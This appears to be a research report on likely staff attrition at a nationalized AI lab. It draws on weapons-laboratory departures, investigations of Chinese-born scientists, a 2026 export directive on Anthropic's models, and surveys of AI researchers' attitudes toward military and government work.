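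Livermore's headcount fell from 8,057 in October 2006 to 7,104 in March 2008. The drop is poor evidence of how staff judged the new operator, because about 450 of those who left were supplemental laborers or people on fixed-term contracts, and 215 had taken the buyout. The remaining net loss was small, at about 300 people over 17 months, or less than 3% a year. The number who resigned or retired was higher, since new hires replaced some of them.

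Los Alamos found more volunteers for its buyouts. About 450 people had applied to leave by December 2007, according to Physics Today's *450 LANL employees apply to voluntarily leave* (2007), and the laboratory announced 570 buyouts the next month, enough to avoid layoffs. In another program in 2012, 557 of about 7,600 permanent employees volunteered. Los Alamos Daily Post's *LANL Releases Voluntary Separation Program Results* reports that 258 of them worked in fields such as finance and information technology, 152 worked in research and development, 74 were managers, and the rest were technicians and support staff. The volunteers were spread across the laboratory's divisions in largely the same proportions as the whole staff, so researchers were no more eager to leave than other employees.

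The new contracts may have done more harm to the people who stayed. According to Lab Manager, a National Research Council review for Congress found that strained relations between the NNSA and the laboratories threatened the quality of the laboratories' research, but it did not consider the higher fees the root cause. The National Academies' *Report 4 on Tracking and Assessing Governance and Management Reform* (2020) described staff as stressed and heavily burdened by bureaucracy, and said the contractors' leaders did not seem fully aware of their concerns. Average attrition at the weapons sites that year was 6.2%, the lowest in GAO's table. The pandemic had made people reluctant to change jobs, so discontent could grow without many resignations.

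### Departures from government in 2025 and 2026

The federal government lost far more of its staff in 2025 than in any year of GAO's table, and "voluntary" poorly describes many of those departures. Under the deferred resignation program, employees agreed to resign and spent several months on paid leave before leaving the government. When the administration made the offer, it warned staff that it could not promise they would keep their jobs. Employees therefore had to choose between leaving with several months' pay and staying at the risk of being dismissed later without it.

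The best figures come from the Energy Department's Office of Environmental Management, whose federal staff oversee nuclear waste cleanup and are mostly engineers, scientists and contract managers rather than researchers. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) reports that 409 people left in fiscal 2025, 312 of them through deferred resignation. The Tri-Cities Area Journal of Business puts the loss at 38% of the office's workforce. Two years earlier, the attrition rate was 10.6%, according to Government Executive's *Nuclear waste cleanup agency undermined by staff shortages, report says* (2024).

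The other 97 departures amount to about 9% of the workforce, close to the old rate. Some of the 312 people who took deferred resignation would have retired that year anyway, but the program accounts for most of the increase. Almost half of all those who left, 180 people, had mission-critical jobs, so the cuts were not aimed at the people the office could most easily spare. Fourteen nuclear engineers left during the year, and only 19 remained at the end.

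In December 2025, officials told GAO that 59 positions especially important to safety were vacant and that the remaining staff might burn out (Nuclear News, *GAO*, 2026). A third of the federal staff had left Hanford, the largest cleanup site, but work continued, partly because contractors took over some of the federal staff's tasks, according to The Spokesman-Review. The cleanup office said in 2023 that it needed 1,515 people. It now proposes a staff of 950, a lower target that would eliminate most of its reported shortage without any hiring.

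By most press accounts, the Energy Department also fired more than 300 probationary NNSA employees in February 2025, then reversed nearly all the dismissals within days. Those who returned appear in the records as retained, but they had learned how insecure their jobs were. The deferred resignation program did not cover the scientists at Los Alamos and Livermore because they work for contractors. A government that took over an AI lab and kept a contractor in charge could give the lab's researchers the same protection from sudden changes in federal personnel policy.

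Researchers elsewhere in government left in large numbers too. Colleges4us' *Ph.D.s in STEM, Health Roles Fled Federal Agencies* (2026) summarizes an analysis by the journal Science of personnel data from 14 research agencies. In 2025, departures of people with doctorates in science, engineering and health exceeded hires by 11 to 1, for a net loss of 4,224, which implies about 4,600 departures. Relatively few of these people were formally laid off. Most retired or quit, but Science noted that many did so under pressure, including fear of being fired. Agencies had less information than usual about what their staff thought, because the government canceled its annual employee survey for fiscal 2025, as GAO notes.

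The government's AI specialists were particularly exposed to dismissal. The Biden administration had recruited more than 200 of them in 2023 and 2024, and many were still on probation, when staff are easiest to dismiss, as the new administration began cutting probationary employees. Reliable figures on how many left are scarce. In February 2025, 21 engineers, data scientists and other staff of the former US Digital Service resigned together in open protest, saying that they would not use their skills to dismantle public services. They were about a third of the people the administration had kept on when it made the service part of its cost-cutting effort. All of them had accepted lower pay to work for the government, but they had done so under different leaders and for a different purpose.

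### Self-selection

The resignations at the Digital Service point to the main problem with using attrition records to predict how many people would leave a nationalized AI lab. Weapons laboratory staff chose secret government work, but a takeover would also bring in people who would never have applied for it.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a fifth of the researchers at an AI lab resemble the staff of a weapons laboratory and would leave at 6% a year under state control, while the other four-fifths would leave at 40% a year. The figures are invented. A national laboratory that had always hired from the first group would report attrition of 6%. In the first year after a takeover, the AI lab's rate would be

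0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 40% ≈ 33%

The attrition rate would then fall even if conditions never improved, because the people most likely to leave would be gone. Among the original staff, it would be about 20% in the fifth year. After ten years it would be around 7.5%, within the normal range for a weapons site, but only about 11% of the original researchers would still be there. Los Alamos went through a milder version of this in 1945 and 1946, and its modern attrition figures come from the laboratory that remained afterward.

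## Investigations and restrictions aimed at foreign-born scientists

The weapons laboratories' records cover people whom the government trusts. The government trusted Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket engineer at the California Institute of Technology, until 1950. He had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, held a security clearance during the war and gone to Germany in 1945 with an American team that questioned Wernher von Braun. In 1949 he applied for US citizenship. In June 1950 the Army revoked his clearance because the FBI believed he had belonged to a Communist group in Pasadena in the 1930s. Qian denied this, and Iris Chang found no firm evidence of it when researching her biography of him, *Thread of the Silkworm* (1995).

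Qian said he would go back to China if he could not do his work. Officials seized his luggage, arrested him in September 1950 and held him for about two weeks. Immigration authorities then ordered his deportation, but the government would not let him leave because he knew too much about rockets. For five years he had to stay in the Los Angeles area, where he taught and wrote a textbook on control theory. The United States let him go in 1955, during talks with China over American prisoners there.

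In 1956 Qian became the first head of China's missile research academy. China flew a Chinese-built copy of a Soviet missile in 1960, fired a missile carrying a live nuclear warhead in 1966, and launched its first satellite in 1970. The Soviet Union had supplied missiles, drawings and advisers until 1960, so China would probably have built missiles without him, though perhaps more slowly. The five-year delay was meant to make his knowledge out of date, and to some extent it must have, but China mainly needed someone who could train engineers and organize a large program, which he could still do.

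The studies of more recent investigations measure averages over thousands of scientists, and they could easily miss a loss like Qian's.

### The China Initiative

Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight Chinese economic espionage. *The China Initiative must end* (Thorp, 2022) quotes him as naming universities and research institutions among the targets. Some cases involved spying in the ordinary sense, such as that of Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who received a 20-year sentence for trying to steal jet engine technology from GE Aviation.

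In most of the academic cases, prosecutors charged scientists with hiding a post, grant or recruitment contract in China when they applied for US research money. Such a contract was usually legal, but lying about it to a federal agency could be a crime. MIT Technology Review examined the program in December 2021 and found 77 cases, only 19 of which included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the government openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and brought criminal charges against two dozen.

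Many of these charges failed. Police arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2021. His laboratory closed and his research group broke up, and a year later prosecutors dropped every charge. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee after a jury could not agree. Feng Tao of the University of Kansas, the first academic charged, was not cleared until 2024, when an appeals court threw out his last conviction. Other prosecutions succeeded, and C4ISRNET's *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (2026) goes too far in describing the government as having dropped nearly all its charges against ethnic Chinese scientists. An Ohio State rheumatologist, for example, pleaded guilty and went to prison for 37 months. The best-known conviction was that of Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist with no Chinese ancestry, who had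 lied about his ties to a university in Wuhan.

The Justice Department ended the China Initiative on February 23, 2022. Matthew Olsen, who had reviewed it, said that grouping the cases under the name of one country had created a harmful perception of bias, though he did not find that prosecutors had acted out of prejudice. *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans* notes that the department replaced the program with a strategy against threats from several countries.

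Inquiries by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most US medical research, affected more academics than the prosecutions did. In August 2018 the NIH director wrote to universities asking them to look for undisclosed foreign support. By July 2021 the known cases involved 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and 90% concerned China. Science magazine later counted 246 scientists, of whom 103 had lost their jobs. Their employers pushed these 103 out, so they should be counted separately from scientists who left because they felt unwelcome. *Pandora's Box* reports that a later NIH director, Monica Bertagnolli, acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers.

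### The case for scrutiny and the case against

The government can make its argument even if most Chinese scientists are loyal, because China's intelligence law obliges citizens to help the security services, and a scientist with parents in China can be pressured whatever their own views. Senators made this point in a January 2026 letter about the US national laboratories, which had approved as many as 3,200 Chinese nationals for access in recent years. The Washington Times (2026) reports that they believe vetting cannot reliably identify Communist Party members and that the number of applicants can overwhelm the Energy Department's screeners. If a laboratory holds something that would be very damaging to lose, even a small chance of theft per person may be too high.

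Critics reply that the China Initiative caught few spies on campuses. Thorp, the editor of the Science journals, saw little if any evidence that academics had passed real trade secrets to China, and thought the program had not been worthwhile. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors a restrained foreign policy, says the United States has gained from Chinese researchers by attracting able students, keeping many of them through their most productive years, and turning their work into American papers and companies.

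The two sides are partly talking about different risks. A failed prosecution clears one professor but gives little evidence about whether other people are stealing secrets undetected. However, any theft the program prevented must be weighed against the work lost when innocent people left or became more cautious. Economists and sociologists have tried to measure that loss.

### Fear and departures

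Xie and colleagues (PNAS, 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% now wanted to avoid applying for them. Of that group, 84% feared legal liability for a mistake on a form. Yet 89% of all respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

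These percentages are probably too high for the whole population. The Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group formed in response to Gang Chen's arrest, distributed the survey through its members and through Chinese-American professional associations. People who felt wronged had more reason to answer, and respondents could guess the survey's purpose. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that both problems exaggerate the harm. Having "thought about leaving" is also very weak evidence that someone will leave.

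The pandemic is another complication because it brought a wave of hostility toward Asian Americans. When respondents explained why they felt unsafe, 67% cited government investigations and 65% cited anti-Asian hate and violence. Xie and colleagues found that people who had been insulted in daily life were more likely to consider leaving. Fear of doing research still predicted thoughts of leaving after they controlled for these insults, but a survey taken at one time can't establish whether the fear or the thoughts of leaving came first.

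To see who actually moved, they searched a database of scientific papers for authors with Chinese surnames who published their first paper at a US institution and later moved to a Chinese one. The table gives the number of these authors at three-year intervals.

| Year | Engineering and computer science | Mathematics and physical science | Life science | Social science and other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
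| 2012 | 85 | 193 | 192 | 20 | 490 |
| 2015 | 110 | 279 | 294 | 32 | 715 |
| 2018 | 196 | 416 | 393 | 57 | 1,062 |
| 2021 | 298 | 639 | 478 | 75 | 1,490 |

Total annual departures rose by 428 in the three years after 2018, compared with 347 in the three years before, which is consistent with Xie and colleagues' statement that the trend accelerated. In percentage terms, however, growth slowed slightly, from 49% to 40%. The China Initiative therefore made no visible difference to the total if departures were otherwise expected to keep growing at the same percentage rate. If they were expected to rise by the same number each year, the 2021 total was about 80 above the trend, but the 2019 and 2020 totals were together about 80 below it. The counts also don't show what share of scientists left, and the pool of Chinese scientists who could leave may have been growing.

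This part of the study has no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of American pressure from that of Chinese recruitment. China was offering returning scientists more money, staff and prestige throughout the period. Song-Chun Zhu, a prominent case in AI, left the University of California, Los Angeles, and now heads an AI institute at Peking University. A widely shared Chinese article thanked Donald Trump for sending him back, but the chance to run an institute would have tempted many professors who were under no pressure to leave.

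The pandemic, by contrast, probably reduced departures, because flights were scarce and China required long quarantines. One respondent, a US citizen who had already quit his academic post, wrote that his family would have left for good if travel had been possible. The method also dates a move by the scientist's first paper afterward, so someone who left in 2020 may be counted in 2021 or later. It misses anyone who joined a company and stopped publishing.

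Still, the vast majority stayed. In the survey, 61% had thought of leaving, but only about 1,500 scientists went to China in the peak year.

### Research output after the NIH inquiries

The people who stayed did not all carry on as before. Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, compared two groups of senior life scientists at US institutions. The first group, 35,140 people, had written at least one paper with someone in China between 2010 and 2014. The second, 78,086 people, had written with colleagues in other foreign countries but not in China. If the NIH inquiries harmed research, the first group should have done worse than the second after 2018. In simplified form, the model is

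ln(1 + output of scientist *i* in year *t*) = β × (Tiesᵢ × Afterₜ) + αᵢ + γₜ + controls + error

Ties is 1 for scientists who had collaborated with China, and After is 1 from 2019 on. The term αᵢ controls for everything fixed about a person, such as training, and γₜ controls for whatever affected all scientists in a given year. The coefficient β is the extra change among scientists with ties to China.

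Before 2019, the papers a scientist in the first group published in a year went on to collect about 384 citations in total, on average. For papers from 2019 to 2021, the figure was 147. Most of that drop occurred because newer papers have had less time to attract citations. The second group's average also fell, from 114 to 48, but the first group's fell about 9% more on a logarithmic scale, or about 10% more with the controls. Scientists in the first group published about as many papers as before, but had less influence. The data don't show whether their work was less important or other people had become wary of citing it.

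Scientists at universities with publicly known investigations did no worse than those elsewhere, which suggests that the effect spread well beyond the people the NIH investigated. Two of 12 scientists interviewed said the agency had suspended their funding for years, and one of the two had almost closed their laboratory. Others had dropped projects with Chinese partners because any reporting error might lead to an investigation, and so lost access to equipment and students.

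The pandemic is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. China closed its borders more tightly than most countries, which would have especially hurt scientists with Chinese collaborators. Jia and colleagues reply that the gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic, and that leaving out papers about COVID-19 makes no difference. They also found larger losses in fields that depend more on NIH money, a pattern that China's border closure would not obviously explain. The timing is weaker evidence, because a paper from 2019 collects many of its citations in 2020 and 2021, so the pandemic could account for some of the 10%.

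Chinese recruitment is less likely to explain the loss measured here. Jia and colleagues found tentative signs that scientists with ties to China became more likely to leave the United States after 2018, but too few left to affect the results much. Most of the loss came from scientists who stayed in their jobs, so an attrition rate would not have captured it.

### Students who never came

In *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) also compared changes over time in two groups, using CVs and publications to follow students and researchers with ethnically Chinese names and those without. In their May 2025 revision, ethnically Chinese students had become 15% less likely to enter a US doctoral program, and those who did enter one were 4% less likely to stay in the country after graduating. Among ethnically Chinese researchers already in the United States, productivity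 fell by 8% to 11%, and the rate of exit was 10% higher. Exit in publication data can mean that someone has stopped publishing, so this rate does not show how many people moved abroad.

The student results are the clearest evidence that the pandemic was not the only cause, because the first version of the paper measured them between 2016 and 2019. They also suggest that Chinese recruitment was not the whole explanation. In that version, students who avoided the United States became more likely to go to other English-speaking countries, and China's programs for returning scientists would not have drawn them there. Flynn and colleagues conclude that formal policy alone cannot explain the pattern, and attribute it to a sense of hostility. That is plausible, but it means the study measures the effect of the whole decline in relations rather than of the China Initiative in particular. Britta Glennon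 told Knowledge at Wharton that the tensions are mutual.

The estimates for researchers are less reliable than those for students. The first version put the productivity loss at 2% to 6%, so the result depends on how one measures it.

These effects come in the order one would expect, since a student choosing a doctoral program gives up little by going to Toronto instead of Boston, whereas a professor has a house, a laboratory and perhaps children in school. An AI company under state control would probably find it harder to recruit foreign researchers before it lost many of its existing staff.

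### Renewed scrutiny

Some members of Congress want to revive the China Initiative. The House of Representatives passed a bill in September 2024 to re-create it under another name, but the bill went no further. House Republicans tried again through a spending bill in 2025. Other agencies have meanwhile taken up parts of the work. In April 2026, C4ISRNET reported that the Pentagon would use AI to check the professors it funds for ties to China, after a watchdog criticized it for having too few staff. Academics feared that the software would confuse old, lawful collaborations with current, hidden ones. David Cattler, who led the agency that screens people for security clearances until September 2025, said such tools could find patterns in large datasets but that human analysts had to judge context and intent.

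These investigations and restrictions all concerned universities and government laboratories. In June 2026 the government extended the same kind of suspicion to a frontier AI lab, with a rule that applied regardless of what any individual had done.

### The June 2026 directive

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a license before exporting its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, or giving any foreign person access to them. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for general use, had come out earlier that week. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement covered foreign persons anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees.

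Officials were worried because Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique was narrow and exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company had refused. Some observers saw a political motive for the directive, because Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Pentagon since February over military uses of its models.

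Anthropic had no way to check the nationality of its users, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

The Commerce Department acted through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that a particular export needs a license. The department regularly sends such letters about chip sales to named Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The treatment of staff rested on the deemed-export rule, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether that rule fits. The letter restricted the models themselves rather than any particular controlled output, and the department had previously held that potential access to technology alone does not count as releasing it. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, later told Congress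 that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, S&P Global reported.

*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Lutnick sent another letter on June 26, allowing a list of trusted companies and agencies, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5. The letter also allowed access for Anthropic's own foreign employees, who had been shut out of the model for two weeks. On June 30, 18 days after imposing the controls (Spencer Fane, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, 2026), he withdrew those that remained, and Anthropic began restoring customers' access.

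### What it meant for foreign staff

Nobody has published the number of employees the order shut out. Staff with green cards were exempt, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* notes, because export law counts permanent residents as US persons. The order therefore applied to people with temporary status, such as holders of H-1B visas for skilled workers. Anthropic had 219 H-1B approvals between fiscal 2021 and 2026, but that figure includes people who have since left or changed status and omits other visa types. By one estimate, about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, but many are now citizens or permanent residents, so a similar rule would bar far fewer than 70%.

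A researcher barred by the order could come to work on Friday to study a model and be forbidden to open it by that evening, while American colleagues could lawfully continue. NDTV's *US order on AI models leaves Anthropic workers confused*, which draws on a New York Times report, describes general confusion among staff and explanations from management that changed several times. One worker asked colleagues, "Does anyone know what to believe?" Another wondered when it would start to feel as if the government did not want the company to exist.

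Before the letter to Anthropic, administration officials had suggested barring foreign employees at US labs from the most advanced models, according to The Information, but industry objections kept the idea out of the June 2 executive order. After the letter, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told his staff that the company had argued forcefully that American leadership depends on hiring the best people from anywhere (State of AI, *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic*, 2026). The labs were concerned because a general restriction on foreign employees might make it illegal for them to develop frontier models with the staff they had, as Albergotti (2026) pointed out in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*.

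Within hours of the order, there were predictions that many researchers would leave. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, thought the order would probably convince many Chinese-born researchers at American labs to go back to China. Press accounts from the following weeks describe anger and worry but name nobody who resigned because of the order.

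That is weak evidence that such orders are harmless. Eighteen days is too short for most people to find a job abroad, and it made sense to wait while the company's leaders were negotiating almost daily to end the ban. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave employees a strong financial reason to stay a little longer. An H-1B worker who resigns has 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country, and any other American lab might have faced a similar order next. If the ban had lasted a year, foreign researchers would have had little reason to keep waiting.

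The threat to staff remains. In its October stock-market filing, Anthropic warned investors that its positions on AI policy could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel." Lawyers list many unlikely events in such filings, so the warning doesn't show that the government plans any such action. But Rahman (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*, describes real proposals that would weaken visa holders' position, including a fee of $103,265 on some H-1B petitions and an end to the 60-day grace period. Ending the grace period would make it riskier to quit in protest and give researchers who can choose between countries another reason not to choose the United States.

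### Vetting individuals instead of nationalities

A week before the letter to Anthropic, a presidential memorandum had told security agencies to work with willing AI companies, and it listed help with vetting staff among the possible forms of support. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* sets out how this could replace a ban. Defense contractors and chip makers already employ foreigners under technology control plans, documents that specify who may see what. An AI lab could adapt them by matching the depth of each check to the harm a person could do:

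- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists.
- People who use unreleased models, or test models for weapons or hacking abilities, would also answer questions about travel, money and continuing contacts in certain countries.
- The few who could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or disable its safeguards would face something close to a clearance investigation.

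The lab would also record what employees ask its internal models and what the models produce, because a model can generate controlled information that is not in any stored file.

In California, where most of the labs are based, employees have a legal right to see certain background reports about themselves, which makes a confidential counterintelligence check difficult. The government could keep the sensitive material and give the company only a recommendation. Chinese citizens would still be worse off than others. They have no license exception comparable to those for citizens of partner countries. Each application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work while waiting. Under the stricter rules for military technology, the government's policy is to refuse these applications, so a lab might have to keep Chinese citizens out of some weapons-related tests.

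Individual vetting would be much better for staff than the June order, since a researcher with nothing to hide could usually keep working. But the China Initiative also judged people individually, at least formally, and it still frightened people who had done nothing wrong. Questions about contacts in China will take longest to resolve for researchers with parents there. If forgetting to list a conference trip on a questionnaire can lead to a criminal charge, many will react as the grant applicants did and stay away from sensitive work or from the country. Vetting is more likely to retain researchers if honest mistakes have mild consequences, decisions come quickly and those who fail can appeal.

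## Surveys of AI researchers on military and government work

There appears to be no published survey of whether frontier lab staff would stay if the government took control of their company. The closest evidence comes from surveys of AI researchers and engineers in general about military projects, military institutions and government jobs. Most respondents accept some military work, but most object to weapons that kill without human supervision. Fewer than a third of recent AI PhDs said they were likely to consider a government job.

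### Recent surveys

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analyze survey answers from 4,260 AI researchers, which they believe is the largest such sample. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had written recent AI preprints. Of those invited, 7.6% started the survey and 4.3% gave usable answers. Respondents strongly favored government funding for AI in health care and education and were much less enthusiastic about military AI. This is a view about priorities, and someone who would rather fund health care might still work on a defense project.

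Most of these researchers also wanted advanced models to be open source, and a majority thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities. A government takeover would reduce that influence but almost certainly rule out open-source release. However, 77% of the sample worked at universities or research organizations, and O'Donovan and colleagues warn that company secrecy may make it harder to learn what AI researchers think.

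In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signers, who included senior executives, chose to sign and were not surveyed, so their number is weak evidence of their colleagues' views. A person can also want the government's help without wanting to work for it. Still, some signers might accept state control if it was meant to slow AI down but resign if it was meant to build weapons.

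Pollsters have asked the public questions that come closer to nationalization. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* describes a 2026 survey of 1,690 US adults, of whom 69% supported making AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund. Support was lower for using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply with the government, which 35% supported and 45% opposed in a February poll of 1,976 adults, according to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* covers 111 national security experts, who might advise on a takeover but would not have to work under one.

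### Who answered the older surveys

The most detailed evidence on military work dates from 2019 to 2021, after Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone images. In *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) surveyed industry professionals for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They used LinkedIn to find people who listed skills such as machine learning and worked at AI companies in six US metropolitan areas. They emailed about 4,000 of them between March and May 2020 and got 160 responses, some incomplete, a response rate of 4%. A later CSET article reports 164 responses and a rate of 1.4%.

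RAND, a research institute that often works for the US military, surveyed 1,178 software engineers and other technical staff between December 2020 and April 2021. They came from three large Silicon Valley companies, defense contractors and the alumni of leading computer science departments. About 1.1% of the people RAND approached responded. The Department of Defense's *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies* shows that two Pentagon offices paid for the study. Ryseff explains in *Study Recruitment Plan* that RAND wanted engineers at elite companies because employee protests there had begun to affect the Pentagon.

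Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, reached more of their target group. In September and October 2019 they emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading AI conferences, and offered one in ten respondents a $250 gift card. Of those emailed, 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to be academics.

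Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot (2020), in *Career Preferences of AI Talent*, asked about jobs instead of projects. Their 254 respondents, 11% of those contacted, had earned AI doctorates at top US programs between 2014 and 2018.

| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aiken, Kagan and Page | Feelings about working on a Pentagon-funded AI project | 38% positive, 39% neutral, 24% negative |
| RAND | Comfort with AI that uses lethal force unsupervised | 71% uncomfortable |
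| Zhang and colleagues | Whether other researchers should work on lethal autonomous weapons | 58% strongly opposed |
| Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot | Likelihood of considering a government job | 31% likely |

With response rates this low, a modest difference in who replies can greatly change the result. If people with negative views of the Pentagon were half as likely as everyone else to answer the CSET survey, the 24% of respondents who were negative would correspond to about 39% of everyone invited. If they were twice as likely to answer, perhaps to register a protest, the true figure would be about 14%. Aiken, Kagan and Page left defense and security out of some invitations and saw no clear change in the response rate, which is mild evidence that the topic was not discouraging people from answering.

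### How the project changes the answer

Strong opposition to Pentagon-funded AI projects was rare in the CSET survey. Only the main version, which 90 people took, included "extremely negative" as an answer. A small fraction of those 90 chose it, and more were extremely positive.

Aiken, Kagan and Page then tested how much the type of project mattered. They randomly assigned each respondent one of five hypothetical Pentagon contracts and asked whether they would work on it if their employer considered bidding. Two contracts were for using machine learning to predict extreme weather for disaster relief, one in the United States and one worldwide. Two were for developing augmented-reality headsets to make soldiers more effective, also with a national and a global version. The fifth was for improving the Pentagon's office administration.

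Of the respondents asked about the US disaster-relief project, 86% were willing to work on it, as were 81% of those asked about the worldwide version. Only 42% of those asked about the headsets for US soldiers were willing to work on them. Whether a project was national or global made no significant difference. Each group had only 19 to 27 people. The 42% is eight people out of 19, with a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way. The gap between humanitarian and battlefield work is still statistically significant, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

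The most common reaction to the headset projects was to avoid working on them. Very few people in any group would have resigned or threatened to. At a large company, an engineer who dislikes a military contract can usually work on something else. If a government took over an AI lab and assigned everyone to one program, that option would disappear, and some people who now count as mild objectors would have to choose between doing the work and leaving.

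RAND varied its scenarios by distance from the battlefield, destructiveness and the amount of human oversight. Its respondents were overwhelmingly comfortable with AI that audits accounts, helps after natural disasters or organizes battlefield supplies. About a third of the engineers at the three Silicon Valley companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley*. Yet nearly 90% thought military force justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies, according to RAND's key findings, reprinted in UNDEF's *La inteligencia artificial (IA) es clave para el ejército de EEUU*.

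Zhang and colleagues found the strongest opposition because they asked about the most controversial technology. Among respondents, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20% for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6% for military logistics. Zhang and colleagues also asked opponents of each application what they would do if their own organization took it up. For autonomous weapons, 42% of opponents, or 31% of all respondents, said they would resign or threaten to resign. The combined figure is hard to interpret because people give up much less by threatening to resign than by resigning.

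### Why the results seem to clash

Much of the conflict between surveys of AI professionals disappears when one compares similar projects. The CSET survey can be read as showing that most will work with the Pentagon, and Zhang and colleagues' survey as showing that nearly a third might quit over it. But Zhang's respondents weakly supported work on logistics, and RAND's were happy with AI for supply chains. Roughly 74% of Zhang's sample opposed work on weapons that kill without supervision, and 71% of RAND's were uncomfortable with it.

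The results also depend on what each survey asked. CSET asked respondents how willing they were to do the work themselves, RAND asked how comfortable they were with military uses of AI, and Zhang asked what other researchers should do. An engineer may be comfortable with the army using AI for targeting but not want to build it, or may dislike a project but accept it because the team is good.

The CSET survey also covered only US companies, while Zhang's included researchers around the world, most of them academics. But industry and academic researchers in Zhang's survey ranked the three military applications in the same order, so the results probably differ more because the surveys asked about different projects than because Zhang's sample was mostly academic.

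### Earlier contact and trust

In the CSET survey, people who had worked for an employer with Pentagon-funded projects were more positive about such work, especially if they had taken part themselves. Contact may have reassured them, or people who already liked the military may have sought out these jobs. Aiken, Kagan and Page also checked federal contracting records and found that people whose current company had held a Pentagon contract were no more positive than others, which favors the second explanation or something like it. Many of them may not have known about the contract, so simply putting a lab under a defense agency would not necessarily make its staff more positive about the military.

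AI researchers trust the military much less than the public does. Zhang's respondents in the United States rated their trust in the US military to develop AI in the public interest at 0.73 on a scale from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal), while Americans in a 2018 survey rated theirs at 1.56. Zhang's respondents gave the European Union 1.98, and they generally trusted their country's government more than its armed forces.

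In the CSET survey, more than three-quarters of respondents trusted their own employer to develop AI in the public interest, but only a minority trusted the US government, the US military or US technology companies as a group. RAND also found that engineers trusted technology CEOs almost as little as elected officials. A government takeover would therefore replace an institution that many staff trust with one that fewer do. Which agency took over could matter, because CSET's respondents viewed the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, favorably, the National Security Agency slightly unfavorably and the Department of Homeland Security most unfavorably.

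Despite this low trust, nearly all the researchers said national governments should be responsible for limiting the harm from new AI technology. Many evidently want the state to regulate AI but do not trust it to build AI.

### From a defense contract to a government job

An engineer who accepts a defense-funded project normally keeps the same employer, colleagues and company shares, and can often move to another project later. The 38% who felt positive about such projects and the 39% who were neutral were not agreeing to give up any of this.

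Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot found that 31% of the PhDs they surveyed were likely to consider a government job, compared with 75% for academia and 68% for a large company. The respondents cared most about growth opportunities, colleagues and culture, interesting technical problems, and the freedom to pursue their own research. They rated government worse than universities and large companies on all of these, though government jobs appealed to them somewhat for their social impact.

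Actual job choices have also favored companies over universities and government. In 2023, 70% of new PhDs in AI-related fields at US universities took private-sector jobs, according to Fortune (2025).

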